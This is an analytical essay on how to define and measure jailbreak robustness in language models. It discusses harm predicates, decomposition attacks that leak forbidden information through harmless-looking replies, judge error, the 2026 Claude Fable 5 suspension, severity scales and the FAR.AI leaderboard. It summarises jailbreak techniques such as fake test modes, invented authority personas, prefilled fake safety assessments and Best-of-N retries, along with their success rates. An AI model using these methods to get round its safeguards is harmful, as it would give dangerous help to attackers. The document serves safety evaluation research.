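Villa and colleagues define security against every polynomial-time attacker and use the term "negligible advantage". Both terms describe what happens as a security parameter grows, but the paper's definitions have no such parameter. For a fixed model, the restriction to polynomial time therefore excludes no attacker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of a thousand tokens. Nobody could try them all, but the number is constant, so an algorithm that tries every one still counts as polynomial-time. "Negligible advantage" likewise has no meaning for a released model.

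It does not follow that a numerical bound has no meaning either, and privacy research has a proved example. Differential privacy is a property of training methods that add random noise, so that changing one record hardly changes the probabilities of the possible resulting models. Two numbers, λ and δ, measure how strong the protection is. Salem and colleagues quote a theorem that an attacker who tries to tell which of two training sets, differing in one record, produced the model has an advantage of at most

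(e^λ − 1 + 2δ) / (e^λ + 1).

With λ at 0.1 and δ close to zero, this is about 5%. The theorem uses no security parameter or unproved assumption about hard problems, and it holds against an attacker with unlimited computation. It can be proved because the developer chose the noise and knows its distribution. Refusal training has no equivalent component, so a claim about refusals relative to the attacker's access can be stated just as exactly but has to be supported by testing.

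Relations between games can also be stated with concrete numbers. Salem and colleagues call one game reducible to another if any attacker with advantage a in the second can be turned into an attacker with advantage at least c · a in the first. A bound of ε in the first game then gives a bound of ε/c in the second. They warn that the result can mislead when c is small. If c is 1/100, a reassuring bound of 0.1% in the first game gives a bound of 10% in the second.

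Without a security parameter, a developer who wants more margin can't get it by lengthening a key. Cryptographers can often ignore the number of attackers, because negligible quantities stay negligible when multiplied by any polynomial. Concrete bounds, however, add up across attackers, so a claim about one attacker is much weaker than a claim about everyone who might try. If each of 1,000 attackers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

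The phrase "no attacker" is also a problem because, as Salem and colleagues point out, a statement about all attackers is void if one of them can have the right answer built in. Hash functions, which compress data into short fingerprints, have the same problem. Two inputs with the same fingerprint must exist, so a short program that prints them also exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. If any prompt breaks S 90% of the time, some program contains that prompt and wins with a single query. The claim is then literally false, however hard the prompt is to find. Villa and colleagues' game partly avoids this by training the model afresh after the attacker's algorithm is fixed, but that isn't possible for a claim about a named release, which concerns only one model.

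The practical remedy is to count the work of finding the prompt against the attacker's budget. The budget covers all work on S from a stated date, and the attacker starts with what was public on that date. The claim is then about what people can find, and it can expire when somebody posts a working attack.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) narrows the problem to which harmful outputs a model can produce from one given prompt under a given method of choosing tokens. It proposes a systematic search, called a jailbreak oracle, that either finds such an output or gives evidence that it covered the likely outputs within its computing budget. This oracle is a tool for testers, not an interface for the attacker. For a single prompt, the search can replace relying on random sampling to find a harmful output, but it does not determine which of the 10^5000 prompts to examine.

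### Why safety needs a usefulness condition

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" holds a TEXT attacker to an advantage of zero, because the attacker wins no more often than someone with no access to it, but nobody would want to use it. Under the completeness condition in Villa and colleagues' framework, such a program has p equal to zero, because refusing a harmless question is unacceptable. That condition is too strict for a chatbot because it has to hold for the worst question anyone could choose. A workable alternative is an average: *on ordinary requests drawn from a stated source, with no attacker present, S gives an acceptable reply with probability at least u.* Published bounds on ε are comparable only if the systems also meet similar values of u.

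Cunningham and colleagues do something like this when they compare their older pair of classifiers with a newer design that reads each reply together with its prompt. Before testing, they set the thresholds so that each design would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Otherwise, one design might have done better only because its threshold was stricter. They report a refusal rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's own traffic for the final system, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

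These figures cover only what the classifiers flag. They omit excessive refusals by the model itself, so they are weaker than a full usefulness condition. An average can also hide much higher rates for some users. If 1% of conversations concern chemistry or biology and all the flags fall there, an overall rate of 0.05% means one in twenty of those conversations is blocked. A hospital or a university laboratory would want u measured on its own requests.

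Some safety conditions may rule out usefulness altogether. Villa and colleagues argue this for the strong form of privacy in which an attacker cannot tell which of two nearly identical training sets produced a model. They consider a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures, and suppose that the attacker's chance of naming the right training set is at most 1/2 + a. Flipping the labels one at a time changes the classifier's behaviour only slightly at each step, yet after n steps it should call every cat a dog. If the training method treats the two labels alike, the classifier can be right with probability at most

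1/2 + n · a.

When *a* is negligible in the cryptographic sense, this is no better than tossing a coin, and Villa and colleagues conclude that such privacy conflicts with usefulness. The conflict can disappear with concrete numbers. For example, with 10,000 pictures and *a* = 1%, the bound is far above 1, so it restricts nothing.

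## What counts as a successful attack

Two Anthropic models were out of service for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a disagreement over the harm predicate, the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got one of them, Claude Fable 5, to do something its safeguards were set to block. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same thing. Both statements can be true. Whether the safeguards failed depends on whether the harm predicate counts anything they were set to block, or only what weaker models can't do.

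At least four predicates are in use. Each has a published source, but no standard sets them side by side.

| Harm predicate | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|
| Forbidden output | One reply contains material the system should have refused |
| Universal jailbreak | One technique works on most harmful requests in a domain |
| Information gain | The replies together teach the attacker something forbidden, even if each is acceptable alone |
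| Capability gain | The attacker can do harm that existing tools would not have allowed |

### Forbidden outputs and universal jailbreaks

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) write the first predicate as a formula in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Every prompt q has a set T_q of impermissible outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the reply falls in T_q and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no prompt and reply ever score 1. Almost no chat model could meet this definition literally, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any reply is possible. Testers therefore measure how often the attacker scores 1.

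Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model breaks within one attempt at a jailbreak seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that is also based on refusals but gives models credit for answering harmless requests too.

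If we define T_q as whatever the operator's filter is meant to block, its contents change whenever the operator changes that policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a change after which the filter blocks far fewer benign biology requests than it did at launch. A reply that counted as a bypass in the first week could be ordinary service later, even though the attacker learned the same thing from it.

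A universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a single forbidden output, so a system can repeatedly produce forbidden outputs and still have no known universal jailbreak. Testers also define success differently. Cunningham and colleagues required detailed answers to all eight of their target questions, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to jailbreak a model reliably.

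The absence of a universal jailbreak mainly affects how much time an attacker needs. Suppose a domain contains 100 harmful tasks and each needs its own technique, which takes ten hours to find. An attacker who wants to complete all of them must spend 1,000 hours, most of which a universal jailbreak would save. An attacker who wants to complete only one spends ten hours either way, so the absence of a universal jailbreak protects well against the first attacker but hardly at all against the second.

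### Harmless replies that add up

Both of those predicates test whether a reply is harmful in itself. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "security adversary" for an attacker who needs a harmful reply. Their "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any single reply looks harmful.

Their version of this attacker uses two models. A small model, which the attacker controls, breaks a forbidden question into innocuous ones and sends them to a larger, filtered model. The small model extracts the relevant parts of each reply, may ask further rounds of questions, and combines the pieces into an answer. The attacker needs only TEXT access to the larger model. Many of the sub-questions have legitimate uses, so there is no good reason for a filter to block them.

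To measure what the attacker learns, Glukhov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with known answers. They read off the probability that the small model gives to the correct option before the attack, p₀, and after it, p₁. These probabilities come from the attacker's own model, so the attack does not require PROBS access to the target. The impermissible information leakage is

IIL = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

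The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ gives the second rise more weight. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores about 0.02 and the second about 1.98.

A small example shows why checking replies one at a time fails. An attacker faces a question with four equally likely options. Three harmless replies each rule out one wrong option, so the probability the attacker assigns to the right answer rises from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. The three steps leak about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.69 when measured separately, which adds up to 0.99, but the leakage from start to finish is 1.39. A filter that allowed up to 0.7 per reply would pass all three, and the attacker would know the answer. The same conversation scores zero at every step under the forbidden-output predicate.

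Glukhov and colleagues took biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and kept only those that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. They used the same classifier to screen the target model's inputs and outputs. They compared their decomposition attack with PAIR, an established method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target answers it. A typical attack involved six exchanges.

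| Attack | Attacker's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

An attacker who starts from a blind guess among four options gains about 0.95 by ending 81% sure of the right answer, and about 0.43 by ending 55% sure. The flags matter as much as the leakage. With Llama 8B on biology, the classifier raised about one flag in every 33 decomposition attacks, or roughly 200 exchanges, so an operator who closes accounts after several flags would take a long time to notice this attacker.

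The comparison with PAIR has two weaknesses. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four pairings, but not for Mistral 7B on chemistry (p = 0.317). The choice of questions also favoured decomposition, because PAIR has to get the forbidden question itself past a classifier known to flag it, which Glukhov and colleagues suggest as a reason for PAIR's lower scores. The comparison doesn't affect the finding that matters for harm predicates, which is that decomposition leaked a good deal of information while triggering few flags.

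Leakage also depends on the attacker. A model that can already answer the question has p₀ close to 1 and gains almost nothing from replies that helped a weaker model a lot. The baseline here was the small model working alone, without a search engine or a textbook. Some of the measured gain might have been available from a library, in which case the attacker gained information but no capability that was otherwise out of reach.

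Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the total expected leakage, for instance by sometimes returning an empty reply, and accept that this makes the model less useful to honest users. An operator would also have to track leakage across a whole account, and an attacker could still spread the questions across several accounts or providers.

### Judges and narrow predicates

Answers to multiple-choice questions can be checked against an answer key, but most jailbreak research has no equivalent. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the goals of attacks on machine learning have become ill-defined as the field moved from image classifiers to language models. In the older work, an attacker could change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Anyone could check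 both conditions. Someone attacking a language model can usually send any text and succeeds if the reply is "harmful", but developers, researchers and judges disagree about what that word means.

An access set and a budget repair part of this, because they fix what the attacker may do. The meaning of "harmful" is still open. Most researchers hand that question to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list three ways in which such judges go wrong:

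- Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the target, so that a strong attack looks like a failure or a weak one like a success.
- A defence may resemble the judge. In the extreme case, a developer uses the judge itself as an output filter, and the defended system gets a perfect score by construction.

Human judges do not solve the problem either. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

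Even modest error rates distort the results when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of replies are harmful, the judge will report

0.90 · 2% + 0.05 · 98% = 6.7%,

and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be mistakes. An automated attack makes this worse if it keeps trying until the judge accepts a reply, because false successes pile up over repeated tries just as real ones do. The search finds the judge's weak spots as readily as the model's.

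A judge's errors can also make the reported success rate too low. If an attack really succeeds 20% of the time, the judge above would report 22%. But if the attack disguises its output so well that the judge recognises only 20% of the harmful replies, the reported rate falls to 8%, even though the disguised attack is more dangerous.

One response is to use a fixed judge and publish it. The harm predicate then becomes a program, and two laboratories that test the same system can expect similar results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does something similar in its jailbreak benchmark, which grades replies with the same rubric with and without an attack and reports the difference. The judge's constant errors partly cancel in that difference, but they cancel poorly when the attack changes the style of the replies, because the judge may then make different errors with and without the attack.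 In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a new description of the harmful behaviour changed the scores of identical outputs, which is a good argument for fixing the judge's instructions too. But a claim about a fixed judge covers only what that judge will accept, so a developer can make it true by training against the judge without making anybody safer.

Rando and colleagues prefer narrow, formal sub-problems for scientific work, modeled on the pixel limit. A narrow criterion for success might be that the attacker can now choose the right option in a multiple-choice question, or that a piece of code breaks into a test machine. This removes most judge error because a program can check the result, but it leaves a gap between the test and the harm people care about. Knowing the right answer to a question about pathogens is far from being able to grow one, and the test's name includes the word "proxy"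 to acknowledge this.

Rando and colleagues accept fuzzy goals in research into real vulnerabilities when the potential harm is clear and immediate, and they ask researchers to state which kind of research they are doing. This is sensible advice for papers, but it is harder to apply when a government and a company must decide within hours whether a jailbreak is serious. The Fable 5 case suggests that a checkable result would not have settled their disagreement.

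### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests, so those safeguards were the main barrier between ordinary customers and Mythos-level abilities.

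Jailbreak claims followed almost at once. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* covers one by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. VPN Central distinguishes persuading a model not to refuse from defeating the external classifier that guards the highest-risk categories. This distinction is useful for identifying which safeguard failed, but a harm predicate has to be based on the model's output. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) contradicted Anthropic, reporting that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

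On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the jailbreak behind the order as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's June 30 account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

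Little is publicly known about the government's reasons, and most of it comes from Anthropic, the company the government acted against. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement for the order's national security grounds, and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the signatory. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security newsletter article, interprets the concern as being that jailbreaks could give a frontier model's offensive abilities to people who would misuse them.

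Anthropic's defence relied on two criteria for what counts as harm. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US and British governments, outside firms and its own staff. It also said that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

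Under the forbidden-output predicate, however, the Amazon researchers could reasonably claim success. Anthropic's list of Fable 5's intended restrictions, published after the model's return, puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers should block. Nobody needed a judge to decide whether the code demonstrated the vulnerability. The parties could agree on every fact about the output and still disagree about whether it mattered, so neither a fixed judge nor a checkable predicate would have settled the dispute.

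The government also had a stronger case for caution than its letter made. A demonstration on a few simple vulnerabilities shows only the minimum a technique can do. Weaker models can match the demonstration, so those particular outputs were harmless, but the technique might still have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 may be able to do things the weaker models can't. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post doesn't describe testing it on harder targets. Three days after the release, an official who had seen one way past the safeguards on those abilities had some reason to ask how much it exposed. On the published evidence, though, this probably didn't justify cutting off every customer.

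On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

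How well the fix worked depends on what counts as a successful attack. The technique used to get forbidden outputs from Fable 5 and now almost never does. But when the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 can probably supply the same answer, so the fix may have changed very little about what the attacker can learn.

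### Grading severity instead of counting wins

After the suspension, Anthropic moved from a yes-or-no test to three categories of jailbreak. Minor jailbreaks get answers only to requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

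With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, running from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that needs an expert to separate the good results from the bad scores lower.
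- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

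If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the axis scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but never lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a technique worked only once but uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique's capability gain would be zero or close to it. An assessor who suspected that the technique would also work on harder targets would score it higher. The scale therefore hasn't removed the disagreement of June 2026, but it helps by giving the two sides a specific number to dispute.

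Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would count as serious. The same behaviour today would rate only CJS-0. The baseline has changed because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

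Capability gain corresponds to the advantage in the game, Pr[win] − G, and Log4Shell shows that the baseline G must be stated with a date. A severity score, like a safety claim, can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The score can rise as well as fall, since publishing a technique raises its discoverability.

Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, calls it "an open question" that might benefit from common practice across the industry in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In a later report on cyber risks, the Forum noted that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace in defensive work.

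A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a large change. Suppose attackers succeed at some task 10% of the time, and each of the next ten models adds five percentage points. No release looks alarming compared with what was available the day before, but together they raise the success rate from 10% to 60%. A developer can avoid this by reporting the gain since a fixed date as well as the gain over current tools, though the draft scale doesn't require it.

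The baseline should also include only what attackers can use. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers with WEIGHTS access fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model OpenAI planned to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. When compared with existing models, it did worse than OpenAI's o3. But o3 was a closed model behind filters and account rules, and an attacker running gpt-oss on a private computer faces neither. Anthropic's comparison was stronger on this point because, according to Anthropic, other public models found the Amazon vulnerabilities without any jailbreak.

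The four axes mix parts of the game that an access-relative claim separates. Capability gain and breadth belong to the harm predicate, ease of weaponization mostly concerns the budget, and discoverability concerns how many attackers know the technique at the start. None of the axes covers the access set, so a technique that needs only TEXT could get the same score as one that needs PREFILL. An operator can disable PREFILL in an afternoon but would have to close the service to disable TEXT.

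The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but warns that CVSS has been a poor guide to what to fix first. CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does, and the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on it. The draft has a similar gap, since the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls live infrastructure. Resilient Cyber would also move the scale to an independent body, preferably the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a rival scheme. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that scheme.

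Who assigns the scores matters at least as much as the axes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports from experience as the head of FAR.AI that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for fixes. Developers have an interest in low scores, and testers have a weaker interest in high ones because serious findings bring them more attention.

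The US government has its own reasons to want a scale. While the controls were still in force, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the government to set up a standing process for collecting jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and responding in proportion. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is withholding the text from the public. Developers' customers therefore can't tell which harm predicate would lead to another suspension.

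In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, lists three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three axes of the draft that Anthropic and its partners published in the summer. Ferreira's list doesn't include discoverability, but a headline's summary is too little evidence to conclude that the Forum dropped it. It is also unclear how the Forum sets the baseline or weights the scores.

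## Attackers who can only send text and read replies

Every customer of a chat service has TEXT access. An attacker with this access sends a conversation and gets back either a finished reply or a notice that the service has blocked the request.

Services differ in how much of the conversation users can write. On a website, users write only their own messages. Through an application programming interface (API), which lets software call the model directly, they can usually also write the system prompt and invent earlier turns in which the assistant seems to have already complied. All of this counts as TEXT here, because the model still writes its entire new reply. An attacker who writes the start of that reply also has PREFILL. No published standard sets this boundary, so a claim about TEXT attackers should specify which parts of the conversation they controlled.

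In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. They used DeepSeek's official API to ask for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request.

| Attack | What the attacker wrote | Attacker's time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that imitates a developer's test mode | User message | 15 minutes | 100% |
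| Invented user with special authority | User message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Fake safety assessment at the start of the reply | User message, system prompt and start of reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that needed the least access took the least time and never failed. Somebody had posted it on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without any changes. Extra access could not have raised a 100% success rate, so we can't tell from this comparison how much PREFILL would help against a stronger system. The result does show that testing with direct requests reveals little, since this model would have passed such a test perfectly.

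### Longer conversations and repeated attempts

Attackers limited to text can also spread an attack over several messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who did this succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Automated attacks that sent a single message had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. The comparison replaced both software with people and single messages with conversations, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

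Cisco's *proprietary problems*, an analysis of 15 models, suggests reporting success rates for paired testing regimes side by side and manually reviewing any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Single-turn and multi-turn attacks are a natural pair, because a low success rate for single-turn attacks may not predict a low rate for multi-turn attacks.

An attacker can also start again after a failed attempt. In 2024, researchers introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many copies of a request, each randomly altered with changes such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, and counts the attack as successful if any copy works. It needs only TEXT access, and its success rate kept rising as attempts reached the thousands. More recently, the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes a crossover between polynomial and exponential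 growth in the attacker's success.

The two kinds of growth lead to very different results when an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose 1% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts each. If the unbroken share falls as 1/k, where k is the number of attempts, 0.1% will remain after 1,000 attempts. If it falls exponentially, the share remaining will be 10^(−20), which is effectively none. A developer who has tested with 100 attempts can't predict the result of 1,000 without knowing which pattern applies.

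### The FAR.AI leaderboard

The most detailed public comparison of systems under TEXT access is the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models through their APIs. They tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after its suspension ended.

The attacks come from a pool of 67 techniques, most of which Timm and colleagues adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The 23 core techniques can each carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as a gap in a document. The rest are 21 additions (such as an invented persona), 17 transformations (such as encoding the text) and six fixed follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another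 500. Both sets covered the core techniques about evenly.

All of these attacks are static, meaning that nobody changes a prompt after seeing how the target responds. Even the follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

The test has 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the testers first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and continued only with those that worked on at least four. They tried these on 24 new requests and again kept only those that worked on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them (54 requests).

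| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the expert's advantage is larger in percentages than in raw counts. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

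Sending the same request repeatedly was enough to get some models to comply. When the testers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the testers spent on the search divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who screens combinations on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. By this measure, a jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the search found nothing. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, where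 the estimate for a first success is $206. Both measures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

The launch post also says that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report contradicts this for biology, where neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for that model.

Errors by the judge may explain part of that result. Three automated evaluators score each reply, and all three must accept it. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, the evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed jailbreaks at this rate for every technique, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology they missed a third, so even a technique that always worked would score about 67% on average. The misses can't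 be spread quite so evenly across techniques, because the expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

The zeros for Claude and GPT look more reliable. People checked 200 randomly chosen replies from two earlier models in those families, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no real jailbreaks, so the evaluators had none to miss in that sample.

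### What zero successes can show

Suppose a share p of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random draws all miss them is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely are implausible, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 draws and no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the pool works. The pool has more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% of it would still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. That is an upper limit and not an estimate, and the true number may be zero.

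The bound becomes weak once the attacker can test many combinations. If 0.3% of the pool works, an attacker who tests 100 random combinations has about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and one who tests 1,000 has a 95% chance. A clean test therefore provides almost no assurance against an attacker who can search as much as the tester did.

It also applies only to attackers who draw at random from this pool. The expert did not pick their 500 combinations at random, so 3/500 has no clear meaning for them, except perhaps as a statement about what the same person would choose next. For Grok 4.5, a combination chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely to work as a random one. An attacker who already has a working prompt needs only one attempt, however rare such prompts are in the pool.

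The $14,000 estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is based on the same rule. Timm and colleagues interpret it as 95% confidence that an attacker must spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This is too strong, because the rule gives a lower limit on the average cost for attackers who search at random, and some of them will spend less than the average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, one in ten attackers would find a universal jailbreak within about 35 combinations.

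The estimate also looks too high for an attacker who first screens each combination on eight requests. Timm and colleagues give this attacker the same limit as one who runs the full test of 103 requests every time. By their formula, nearly all the combinations would fail the screen against a model this robust, so the search would cost about a thirteenth as much, which would put the limit at roughly $1,100.

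Random search was still useful. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, its success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the expert's search. It was therefore good at finding where these models were weak, though it greatly understated how weak they were.

When a test finds no successful attacks, how reassuring that is also depends on whether more determined attempts usually succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports real progress in safeguards but says their team has still jailbroken every model it has tried to test.

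### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also turned its attack pool into a requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence:

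- monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal activations
- independent filters on inputs and outputs
- training that makes the model put the operator's instructions above the user's
- tests that combine jailbreak techniques instead of trying them one at a time

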